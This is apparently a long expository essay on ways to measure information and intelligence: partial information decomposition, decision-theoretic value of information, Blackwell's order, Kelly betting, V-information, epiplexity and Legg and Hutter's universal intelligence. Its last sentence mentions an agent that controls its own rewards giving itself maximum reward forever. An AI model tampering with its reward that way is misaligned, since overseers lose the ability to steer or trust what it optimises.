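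There are four unknown parts but only three known quantities: the mutual information of the target with the first source, with the second, and with both. Suppose the target is the pair of coins (A, B). Each coin carries 1 bit about it, and together they carry 2. These figures fit either 1 unique bit from each coin with no redundancy or synergy, or 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit with nothing unique. Williams and Beer's formula gives the second answer. Their critics found this absurd, since the coins are independent and carry information about different halves of the target. Some of them ruled it out by adding an axiom that when the target is a copy of the sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here.

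That axiom causes a contradiction when there are three sources, as Johannes Rauh and colleagues showed in 2014. In their example, the sources are A, B and their exclusive-or C, and the target is all three together. Each source carries 1 bit about the target. Any two sources are independent, so by the axiom they have no redundant information about the target. The three sources should then provide 3 separate bits, but the target has an entropy of only 2 bits, because any two sources determine the third. Some part of the decomposition must therefore be negative, which makes no sense for an amount of information. A theorist can keep the axiom, keep all the parts non-negative, or abandon this way of dividing up information. No formulation can satisfy all of the original intuitions, because they contradict one another.

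## What makes information valuable to a decision-maker?

Mutual information depends only on probabilities. The thermostat's sensor delivers 0.531 bits no matter how much the temperature matters to its owner. Decision theorists and economists instead measure a signal by how much it improves a choice that someone has to make. On this measure, a signal with fewer bits can be worth more than one with more bits, and two people can rank the same pair of signals in opposite orders.

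### Partitions and noisy signals

The simplest way to represent information is a partition, which sorts the possible states into groups. The observer learns which group contains the actual state and nothing else. If the state is a whole number from 1 to 10, "odd or even" is the partition into {1, 3, 5, 7, 9} and {2, 4, 6, 8, 10}. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies within one of the other's groups.

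Real instruments make errors, so economists usually describe a signal by the probability of each reading in each state. Azrieli and Lehrer (2004), in *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, call this description an information structure. The sensor reads "cold" 90% of the time in a cold room and 10% of the time in a warm room.

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) turns noisy signals back into partitions by attaching a random number x between 0 and 1 to the state. Suppose a sensor reports whether a room is cold or warm, and errs whenever x is below 0.1. The reading "cold" then corresponds to the pairs (state, x) in which the room is cold and x is at least 0.1, or the room is warm and x is below 0.1. The sensor partitions these pairs, although it does not partition the states.

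### What a reading is worth

In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, defined the value of information as the amount by which a person expects to do better by choosing after a signal instead of before it. If a is the action, ω the state and s the signal, this is

V = Σ P(s) max_a E[u(a, ω) | s] − max_a E[u(a, ω)].

The sum uses the best action for each reading, while the last term uses the best single action for someone who has no reading.

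Suppose a landlord can pay £50 to heat an empty house, which is cold or warm with equal probability. If it is cold and she leaves the heating off, frost does £100 of damage. Without a sensor, she expects to lose £50 whether or not she heats the house. With the 10% sensor, she heats only when the reading is "cold". Heating then costs £25 on average, and the 5% chance of missing a cold house adds £5. Her expected loss falls to £30, so the sensor is worth £20 to her.

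If frost would do £1,000 of damage instead, the same sensor is worth nothing, because its reading never changes what she does. Even after a "warm" reading, there is a 10% chance that the house is cold, so the expected damage is £100 and she pays for the heating anyway. The reading still carries 0.531 bits of information about the house.

The value of information to a risk-averse person can be measured in more than one way. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the gain in expected utility from the buying price, which is the most that someone should pay for the signal, and advises against using the utility gain to compare information across problems when risk attitude matters. The two measures can rank information differently for the same person. Suppose her utility is the square root of her wealth in pounds, and her only wealth is what she wins by guessing a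 coin toss. One game pays £20 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Another pays £130 for a correct guess and £100 for a wrong one. A tip that reveals the toss raises her expected utility by 2.24 in the £20 game and by 0.70 in the £130 game. But the most she would give up from her winnings for the tip is £15 in the £20 game and £15.49 in the £130 game.

### A number from 1 to 10

Two signals can carry the same number of bits but differ in value to a decision-maker. For someone guessing a random whole number from 1 to 10 with no information, the best guess is 5.5, which has an expected squared error of 8.25. Learning whether the number is above or below 5.5 moves the best guess to 3 or 8, which is never more than 2 away from the number, and cuts the expected squared error to 2. Learning whether the number is odd or even moves the best guess only to 5 or 6, which can still be wrong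 by 4, and cuts the expected squared error only to 8.

Suppose an even-money bet of £1 on whether the number is odd or even replaces the guess. Someone who knows the parity wins the pound every time. Knowing that the number is below 5.5 helps only a little, because three of the five remaining numbers are odd, so a bet on odd earns 20p on average. The table adds a signal that reveals only whether the number is 10.

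| Signal | Bits | Reduction in squared error | Gain on the parity bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below 5.5 | 1 | 6.25 | £0.20 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 0.25 | £1.00 |
| Whether it is 10 | 0.469 | 2.25 | £0.20 |

Learning whether the number is 10 gives the guesser less than half as many bits as learning its parity, but is worth nine times as much.

A reader raised the parity example in the discussion of Wentworth's 2021 essay on ad hoc mathematical definitions. He wanted to know what makes one way of categorising things better than another. He had rejected mutual information because it gives no partial credit for a near miss, and had settled on squared error, but said he had no principled reason to prefer it to, say, absolute error.

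Wentworth replied that mutual information was the right idea, and that the explanation lay in how the world is arranged. If the number is the height of a wall in bricks, the rough height affects whether a bookshelf fits inside the building, whether the wall's shadow reaches the neighbour's garden and whether someone can see the wall from across town. Whether the number is odd or even affects hardly anything beyond the wall, because noise in other things soon wipes out its influence. On this view, people care about rough height because it carries information about many other things they care about.

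Another reader offered a counterexample in which someone takes extremely detailed microscope images of one brick and buries the hard drives on the moon. Most of the information about the wall that exists far from it is then on those drives, but it is still useless to a person choosing a ladder. Wentworth answered that what matters is the number of different places where a fact leaves traces, and the drives are only one place. He had also studied networks of random variables in which each variable is directly linked to only a few others. When he fixed one small group of variables and examined many distant groups, roughly the same few facts about it could be learned from most of them.

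This plausibly explains why height usually matters more than parity. But it is a claim about which decisions are common, so the definition still has to refer to the decision. Someone who has bet on parity still wants to know it, however few traces it leaves. The reader concluded that usefulness depends on the information, the utility function and what the observer can work out. Wentworth's answer seems to explain the typical case without refuting this.

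### Signals that are better for every purpose

Some signals are better than others whatever the decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) adopted a definition under which one experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, every pattern of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. He proved that this holds whenever the second experiment can be produced by adding noise to the first, which economists now call garbling. He could then prove the converse only for problems with two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with proving the general equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removed that restriction.

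According to Blackwell's theorem, signal A is at least as valuable as signal B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give the argument for the easier direction. Someone who has A can add the noise themselves, obtain a reading with the same error rates as B, and then follow whatever rule they would have used with B. For example, someone with the 10% sensor can flip one reading in eight at random to get a 20% sensor, so no decision-maker has a reason to prefer the 20% sensor. The harder direction is that if B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better for some decision.

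For most pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's order doesn't rank them. When the signals are partitions, one is a garbling of another only if the other refines it. For example, there are 511 ways to divide the numbers from 1 to 10 into two groups, and none of them refines another, so Blackwell's order ranks no pair of them. Mutual information ranks them all, with many ties, because it assigns each a number.

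Noisy signals give less obvious cases. Suppose an intermittent sensor shows nothing 40% of the time and is always right when it shows a reading. If the house is equally likely to be cold or warm, this sensor carries 0.6 bits of information, compared with 0.531 bits for the sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Each sensor is worth the following to the landlord, who still pays £50 for heating.

| Possible frost damage | Value of 10% sensor | Value of intermittent sensor |
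|---|---|---|
| £100 | £20 | £15 |
| £200 | £15 | £15 |
| £1,000 | £0 | £15 |

Neither sensor is a garbling of the other. The intermittent sensor often provides certainty, which no processing of the 10% sensor's readings can produce. Guesses that fill the intermittent sensor's gaps will be wrong about half the time, so its overall error rate is 20%, and adding noise can't reduce that to 10%.

The intermittent sensor also carries more bits than the 10% sensor for every other starting probability strictly between 0 and 1. Rauh and colleagues point out that even an advantage this general doesn't guarantee at least equal value in every decision, so they distinguish "Shannon information" from "Blackwell information."

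Blackwell's order can fail to rank a precise instrument above a less precise one, as Erich Lehmann found in 1988 for instruments with uniform errors. Suppose three thermometers have errors spread evenly over 1 degree, 1.5 degrees or 2 degrees either way. The 1-degree thermometer ranks above the 2-degree one, because adding or subtracting a degree at random turns its readings into the other's. But it doesn't rank above the 1.5-degree one. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, and someone bets on whether it is odd or even when rounded down to a whole degree. A reading from the 1-degree thermometer leaves a two-degree interval, which is always half odd and half even, so the reading doesn't help with the bet. A reading from the 1.5-degree thermometer does help, because it leaves a three-degree interval, which is usually more odd than even or the reverse.

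Economists who find this too strict consider only decisions in which higher states call for higher actions, such as choosing how much cooling to use. The 1-degree thermometer then ranks higher, but only because this restriction excludes bets on parity. Ranking more signals requires excluding some uses people might have for them.

### When bits measure value

For one kind of decision-maker, the value of a signal equals the number of bits it carries. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly considered a gambler who receives a tip over a noisy channel before each bet, bets at fair odds and reinvests the winnings. The maximum exponential growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

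If the bets are on fair coin tosses and the tips are right 90% of the time, the gambler should stake 80% of the capital each time. A right tip multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2. The growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531,

which is also the mutual information between the tip and the toss. Kelly stressed that the rate matters here even though nobody is encoding any messages. Shannon's coding theorem doesn't apply to a sensor whose input no one can encode, but Kelly's result does.

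A tip raises the gambler's best growth rate by the mutual information between the tip and the outcome, even when the odds are not fair. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, shows this by comparing the best growth rates with and without the tip for any fixed odds. In both cases the gambler spreads the whole capital over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, so the odds contribute the same amount to each rate and cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

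This gambler has no preference between the two one-bit signals about the number from 1 to 10. Either signal leaves five candidates, and if each number pays ten times the stake, putting a fifth of his capital on each candidate doubles his money. He would prefer the intermittent sensor, whose tips give 0.6 doublings per bet, to the 10% sensor. A person who can make only one £1 bet would prefer the 10% sensor, which is worth 80p to her, to the intermittent one, which is worth 60p. Bits measure value for the gambler because he cares about the logarithm of his capital and can bet on every outcome.

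Frankel and Kamenica asked more generally which measures correspond to some decision. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if, for some decision problem, it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state. Entropy is valid because it equals this loss when the decision-maker announces a probability for every state and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the one that occurs. The penalty for giving that state zero probability is infinite, and they note that no decision problem with only finite utilities produces entropy. Any other measure is also valid if it is zero at certainty and no signal increases it on average. Variance, for example, is the expected loss when the decision-maker guesses the state and loses the squared error.

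Frankel and Kamenica also give a test for measures of how much information a single piece of news contains. A valid measure is never negative, is zero for news that leaves beliefs unchanged, and gives the same expected total for two signals in either order. The ordinary distance between old and new beliefs fails the last condition. Someone who begins at 50% and is told the truth moves by 0.5. If they first see a reading from the 10% sensor, they move by 0.4, and then by another 0.18 on average when they learn the truth, for a total of 0.58. Squared distance gives 0.25 in either order, and Kullback-Leibler divergence gives 1 bit. An expert whose pay depended on the ordinary distance would earn more by releasing the noisy reading first. Frankel and Kamenica prove that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never reward such delays.

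With two states, every valid measure is a weighted total over yes-or-no decisions like the landlord's. Each decision has a threshold r, the probability of cold above which heating is worthwhile. Weighting all thresholds equally gives variance. Entropy weights each threshold by 1/(r(1 − r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 0 or 1, so decisions with very lopsided stakes count heavily. The intermittent sensor carries more bits because it is better when the stakes are lopsided. However, it removes only 60% of the variance, while the 10% sensor removes 64%.

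Blackwell's order ranks one signal at least as high as another exactly when the first lowers expected uncertainty at least as much on every valid measure of uncertainty. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes this equivalent condition, which dates from 1962. Entropy, measured in bits, is just one of those measures.

### When free information does harm

An expected-utility maximiser acting alone never expects to lose by receiving free information. Whatever she learns, she can still take the action she would have taken without it, and she switches only if she now expects another action to do better. The information's value, averaged over everything she might learn, is therefore zero or more.

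This is true on average, but a single reading can still mislead the landlord or leave her less certain. Suppose she is 90% sure that the house is cold and the 10% sensor shows "warm". She should now think cold and warm are equally likely, so her entropy has risen from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. In *A Note About Negative Information*, the psychologist Todd Gureckis traces a common confusion about "information gain" to this difference. Information theorists usually use the term for the average reduction in entropy, which is never negative, while cognitive scientists often use it for the reduction from one observation, which can be negative.

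The average also uses the observer's own beliefs, as Gureckis explains. The landlord expects the reading to reduce her entropy by 0.21 bits. If the house is warm, nine readings in ten will be "warm", and her entropy will rise by 0.44 bits on average, because those readings move her beliefs closer to the truth but leave her less certain. But if she is mistaken about how often the sensor errs, following its readings could leave her worse off on average than ignoring them.

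When other people are involved, free information can be harmful even if everyone's beliefs are correct. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public news can destroy opportunities to share risk. Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of their crops will fail, with equal chances. The surviving crop will earn £100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of income. If they agree now to split the money, each gets £50 and a utility of 7.07. If a forecaster announces whose crop will fail before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of £100 or nothing, with an expected utility of 5, the same as from a certain £25. Both would pay to delay the announcement until they had agreed to share.

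Private information can hurt the person who receives it too. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth £1,000 to the seller and £1,200 to the buyer, while a bad one is worth nothing to the seller and £200 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, they can trade at £600 and each expects to gain £100. Now suppose the seller gets a free inspection, and the buyer knows about it but doesn't see the result. The seller won't sell a good car for less than £1,000, and the buyer won't pay that much for a car that is worth £700 on average. Only a bad car is sold, at perhaps £100, so the seller's expected gain falls to £50.

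The seller would like to promise to ignore the inspection, but the buyer has no reason to believe this. If the inspection were secret, the seller could keep a good car, sell a bad one for £600 and expect to gain £300. The inspection harms the seller only because the buyer knows about it. The argument about a lone decision-maker assumes that the environment responds only to her actions, but the buyer also responds to what the seller has learned.

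## How much information can an observer with limited computing power use?

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, here 256 bits, by a quick calculation that nobody knows how to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random 128-bit number X, calculates the hashes of X and X + 1, then deletes X. Almost no two inputs share a hash, so the first hash determines X, and X determines the second hash. The two hashes therefore have about 128 bits of mutual information, but they look random and unrelated to anyone who sees them. If the hash function is good, the only way to find the link is to try values of X until one fits. At a billion billion tries per second, trying them all would take more than ten trillion years.

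Mutual information counts this link in full because it depends only on the joint probabilities, however hard they are to compute. Howard's value of information also leaves out this difficulty, since it assumes the decision-maker can work out what every reading implies.

Kolmogorov complexity misses the difficulty for another reason. A program that contains X can hash X, X + 1, X + 2 and so on until it has printed a billion random-looking bits. The complexity of the output is at most 128 bits plus the length of the hashing code, perhaps several thousand bits, although an observer who doesn't know X can't predict any of it. Limiting how long the program may run doesn't help, because the program runs quickly even though finding it takes a very long time. Measures of agents that rely on Kolmogorov complexity, such as universal intelligence, also assume unlimited computation.

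### Information relative to a set of predictors

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information by how much it improves the predictions of a bounded observer. The observer announces a probability for every possible value of Y and loses −log₂ of the probability given to the value that occurs. A predictive family V is the set of rules the observer may use. Each rule f takes a reading x, or no reading (written ∅), and returns probabilities for Y. The smallest average losses with and without the reading are

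H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y|∅) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

and the V-usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The one condition on V is that if a rule in V outputs certain probabilities after some reading, V must also contain a rule that outputs those same probabilities whatever the reading. The observer can then ignore a reading, so V-information is never negative.

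Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and a simple device has to predict whether they differ. The device can announce any probabilities, but it can read only one digit of its input. Neither coin alone helps, so the pair gives the device no usable information. Now suppose someone replaces the first coin in the input with a 1 if the coins differ and a 0 if they match. This step is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information between the input and the answer unchanged, but the device can now read off the answer.

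| Input, in bits about whether the coins differ | Mutual information | Usable by the device |
|---|---|---|
| The two coins | 1 | 0 |
| The rewritten pair | 1 | 1 |
| A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The device does better with the sensor than with the original coins, but the reverse is true for an observer with unlimited computing power. Blackwell's order ranks the first two inputs as equally good because it assumes that a decision-maker can process a signal without computational limits.

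V-information is also asymmetric. If the device predicts both coins from whether they differ, it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and ends with 1, so it gains 1 bit in this direction and none in the other direction. Cryptography relies on much larger gaps of this kind. A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, so for an observer limited to efficient calculations, the input carries far more usable information about the output than the output does about the input.

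Xu and colleagues' main example of useful processing is decryption. Given the public key and unlimited computation, a text and its encrypted form determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with the text's topic. But a program that sorts ordinary texts by topic can use almost none of that information until the text is decrypted. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is only about wording, since the theorem still holds for mutual information and the corresponding claim about V-information is false.

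If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. A rule's average loss, like a language model's, is an entropy plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence. One of the rules in V always gives the true probabilities, so its divergence is zero and the lowest average loss is the entropy, with or without a reading. The difference between these two entropies is the mutual information.

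Other choices of V give other familiar measures. If the observer can announce only bell curves of one fixed width, centred on a straight-line function of x, then V-information is, apart from the unit, the variance in Y that the best straight line explains. Correlation is therefore a sound basis for measuring information when the observer can only fit straight lines. It failed the engineers in Wentworth's story because their adversary could do more. When the observer has no reading, the same bell curves give variance as the measure of uncertainty, while curves with a sharper peak give expected absolute error. The reader who found no principled reason to prefer squared error to absolute error was in effect choosing between two kinds of predictor.

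A restricted observer usually gets less than the mutual information, as *Data Checklist* points out, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a forecaster can only announce "99% heads" or "99% tails". Its average log loss on a fair coin is 3.33 bits without seeing the coin and 0.01 bits after seeing it. The V-information is the difference, about 3.3 bits, which exceeds the coin's 1 bit of entropy because the forecaster does so badly without seeing the coin.

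A limited V makes estimation easier. Wentworth's critics objected that no finite sample can establish that mutual information is near zero. Xu and colleagues proved that if V is not too rich and its rules avoid extreme probabilities, an estimate from N samples is probably close to the true V-information, with an error that typically shrinks like 1/√N. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the estimate assumes the data used to find the best rule and the data used to test it come from the same distribution.

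Xu and colleagues also tried to recover the order of frames in 20-frame videos of two moving digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so they couldn't use it to recover the order. V-information for a particular neural network generally fell as frames got further apart, and they used it to recover the order of frames fewer than nine apart.

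### Structure and apparent randomness

V-information concerns predicting one variable from another. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask how much a bounded observer can learn from a whole dataset, and try to separate this from what merely looks random.

They start from a two-part code. To send some data, one first sends a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then sends the data in a code based on those probabilities, which takes log₂ 1/P(x) bits. A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more than its own extra length. Let P\* be the program that minimises the expected total,

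|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is its length in bits. The only programs allowed are those that can calculate the probability of any dataset, and draw a random one, within T steps. Then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P\*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)].

For example, suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. On the reference machine, suppose a program for fair tosses takes 50 bits and one for 90% tosses takes 80. Adding the bits needed to encode the data with each program gives totals of 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 for the first and 80 + 469 = 549 for the second. If no other program does better, the epiplexity is 80 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469. For 1,000 fair tosses, the two values would be 50 and 1,000. Both are low for a string of zeros, so by epiplexity there is little to learn from either pure noise or plain repetition.

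Time-bounded entropy differs most clearly from Shannon's entropy on pseudorandom data. Suppose a generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from true randomness with more than a tiny advantage ε. A polynomial-time test is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The output has at most k bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed is its only source of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the output's time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 − nε, which is almost the maximum, and its epiplexity is at most c + nε for some constant c.

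To see why, suppose a fast program P could encode some outputs in t fewer bits than their length. Checking whether P saves at least t bits on a string would then be a fast test. P's probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) of the 2^n strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^(−t). The generator's output can pass only slightly more often, since otherwise the test would distinguish it from random strings. Summing over all values of t shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average. A short program for fair tosses already encodes any string in n + c bits, so a long program would add more bits to the total than it saved.

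This proof assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved. It also averages over seeds. If the seed is fixed, a short program can store it and print the string.

The order in which a bounded observer learns X and Y can affect how much information it receives, although their joint Shannon entropy is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove this for a random n-bit string X and a one-way function f that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Predicting X and then f(X) takes about n bits. The reverse order takes more, and the gap exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough.

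The proven results about structure, which epiplexity measures, are much weaker than those about randomness. If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as log n. This lower bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity estimated for some natural data, so the case that real data contains a lot of learnable structure rests on experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity with neural networks

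Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. At each step of training, the network's loss is the number of bits it needs to encode the next example. The sum of these losses, minus the bits the finished network would need for the same examples, estimates how much the network has absorbed. This is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

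This method is only a heuristic. A more rigorous one trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the divergence between them, but it takes two to ten times as long. The heuristic's estimates are typically several times larger than the rigorous ones, but the two methods mostly rank datasets alike, so the rankings are more reliable than the estimates themselves.

One experiment used data from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. A network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 it quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 it made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and there was no measurable epiplexity.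 Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, giving moderate entropy and high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short to write down, so the length of the generating program doesn't explain the difference.

A bounded observer may need a longer program than the one that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues quote the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, in which a reader who predicts the murderer's name must have worked it out from the clues, while the novelist could have chosen the murderer first. To test this idea, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the network. The loss eventually fell to h bits, the least possible, but the computation needed grew exponentially with h. Epiplexity rose in the cases where the network could learn to infer the hidden cells.

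Rule 54 also shows that more computation can reduce epiplexity. Networks that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn shortcuts, such as how moving patterns collide, and the estimated epiplexity rose with the compute budget. Above a certain budget, a network that computed the intermediate rows did better, and the estimate dropped abruptly, probably because the network had learned the short rule that generates the rows. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be unusual for natural data at realistic budgets.

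One experiment tested whether epiplexity predicts anything useful by training networks on chess games with either the moves or the final board written first. Putting the board first raised both entropy and epiplexity, and makes the network infer how the game reached that position. After further training, the board-first network was about as good as the other at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

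They also compared text, chess games and small images, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although images had the most total information, over 99% of it random. This fits the observation that training on text transfers to a broader range of tasks than training on images. In a separate estimate from published scaling laws, re-encoding images into more compact symbols raised their epiplexity substantially, so epiplexity depends on the data's encoding as well as its content.

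Finally, Finzi and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a method for choosing training text had improved a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The chosen text had higher epiplexity than an ordinary sample, as expected, because the method favours text on which the loss is falling fast and the estimate measures how far the loss falls. The model's better performance on other tasks is more informative, but it is only one comparison, as is the result for the two chess formats. They say that epiplexity measures how much structure a network acquires, whatever the structure is about, and that it doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

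### States that only an unlimited observer can tell apart

Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, has a bounded version too. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly to find out whether it is fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and must nearly always recognise a fair coin as fair. With the best test, the chance of mistaking the biased coin for a fair one falls by about 40% with each further toss in the long run. The divergence of the fair coin from the biased one, 0.737 bits, gives this rate, since 2^(−0.737) is about 0.6.

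*Computational relative entropy* (Meyer, Raza and colleagues, 2026) defines its quantity as the best such rate when the numbers of samples and computing steps must both be polynomial. The samples are quantum states, which include ordinary probability distributions as a special case, and the steps are quantum gates, the basic operations of a quantum computer.

Two states can have infinite relative entropy while their computational relative entropy is zero, up to differences too small for any polynomial-time observer to detect. The proof for one pair of states needs no unproved assumption, but preparing those states takes exponentially many gates. Another pair can be prepared efficiently, but the proof for it assumes that there are one-way functions even quantum computers can't reverse.

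A pseudorandom generator that turns a 128-bit seed into 256 bits can produce at most one in 2^128 of the possible 256-bit strings. A truly random string is almost certainly one the generator can't produce, so the divergence of the random source from the generator is infinite. An observer with unlimited computing power can check every seed and find that none produces the string, but to a bounded observer the two sources look the same.

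Under the bounded quantity, unlike the ordinary one, an observer can also gain information from a state that is uninformative by itself. Meyer and colleagues describe two states that a bounded observer can tell apart only with the help of a third state, which is the same in both cases. An unlimited observer gains nothing from the third state, because it can already extract everything the first two contain. Similarly, a decryption key reveals nothing about a message unless someone also has the coded text.

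When computation is limited, a single concept can also have several definitions that are not equivalent. In 1982, Andrew Yao based entropy for bounded observers on how far a source can be compressed when encoding and decoding must both be efficient. Johan Håstad and colleagues gave a source at least k bits of "pseudoentropy" if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source with k bits of real entropy. Researchers have shown that these two definitions can disagree in a setting where everyone shares a random string. Meyer and colleagues' computational entropy is closer to Yao's because it equals the best rate of efficient compression.

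### Who sets the limit?

All of these quantities, unlike Shannon's, require choosing a class of predictors or a limit on computation. Sometimes the observer's known limits determine that choice. An engineer picking a sensor for a thermostat knows what the controller can calculate, and a laboratory picking training data for a particular network knows how much computation is available. Mutual information is the wrong measure in these cases because it ignores those limits.

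Cryptographers don't know which program an adversary will use, so they defend against every efficient one. They usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which is convenient for proofs but only loosely related to what anyone can run. For an input of n bits, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that takes 2^(n/100) steps doesn't, but on a 1,000-bit input the first takes 10³⁰ steps and the second takes only 1,024.

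Measuring V-information for a narrow class of predictors can mislead when nobody knows who the observer will be. Xu and colleagues tested methods that remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from data before anyone uses it for decisions. The methods train a new representation of the data against a network that tries to recover the attribute. On three standard datasets, the attribute stayed well hidden from the kind of network used in training, but other kinds recovered more of it. The low V-information showed only that one class of predictors couldn't find the attribute, not that the attribute was gone.

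Even a well-chosen limit can leave out the computation needed to find a good predictor. Suppose someone intercepts a million messages encrypted with one fixed key. The class of all programs that run within a second includes one with the key written into it, so the messages contain a lot of V-information for that class, even if the interceptor will never find the key. Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits the time for making a prediction but not for finding the rule. They prefer a single limit on both, and they include the time for training the network in their estimates. However, their formal definition selects the best program, P\*, without counting the time needed to find it. Including a 2,000-bit key in the program would save far more than 2,000 bits over a million messages, so P\* would contain the key too.

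The choice of observer is hardest to justify when the question is whether a physical object contains information at all. A bounded measure can distinguish Flint's computer from its metal case, because a simple program can read the object's location from the memory but not from the metal. That makes "accessible" fairly precise. But a laboratory with good enough instruments and computing power might read the case too, and physics doesn't determine whether the laboratory or the simple program is the right observer. Flint wanted a purely physical test, but usable information can't be measured until someone specifies the observer.

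## How is intelligence defined and measured for formal agents?

The best-known formal measure of intelligence, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gives every policy, whether a thermostat's or a person's, a single number between 0 and 1. It sets no limit on the agent's computing power, so the agent's size, speed and energy use don't affect the score. Legg and Hutter had to decide which environments to include, how long the agent has to learn and how much weight to give each environment. Most later criticism concerns the weights.

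### From ten informal definitions to one formula

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists. W. F. Dearborn, for example, called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and Robert Sternberg called it skill in achieving whatever you want within your own culture. Most of the ten describe somebody who has a goal and must learn about unfamiliar surroundings to reach it. Legg and Hutter condensed them into a working definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

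This is the first, clarifying step of Carnap's procedure. Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions for their similar outlook, so there is less consensus behind the sentence than it suggests. They also discussed other definitions. They thought that Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon's definition included the knowledge someone already has, which might make a library intelligent. Definitions that stress the capacity to gain new abilities raise the question of whether a child who learns quickly is more intelligent than an adult who knows more. Legg and Hutter answered that what matters is how quickly the agent learns, because solving a problem at once depends on experience, and solving it eventually may take only trial and error.

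The agent also has to find out what its goal is. Legg and Hutter convey the goal through rewards between 0 and 1, much as trainers use treats to teach a dog a task they can't explain in words. The environment provides these rewards, so specifying an environment also specifies a task.

Next they needed a rule for adding up rewards over time. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and whatever factor one picks, some task needs a longer view. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, had already objected that an adjustable discount factor gives a range of tests when they wanted a single one. Their solution was to admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's value in environment μ is then its expected total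 reward,

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1,

with no discount factor.

The measure still has a time preference, but each environment now has its own. In one example, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) at step k if its action differs from its previous one. About 99.9% of the available reward comes in the first ten steps, so an agent that takes 20 steps to notice the pattern receives almost nothing. If the environment instead gave a reward of 0.001 per success for 1,000 steps, the same agent would receive 0.98. How much the measure favours fast learners therefore depends on the weight given to each kind of environment.

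One objection to the cap is that the real world doesn't limit anybody's total reward. Legg and Hutter replied that the world contains no rewards, because a reward is an interpretation of what happens. The most accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and the cap would belong to that system. They didn't want the agent to control its rewards, since a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compared to a person taking drugs.

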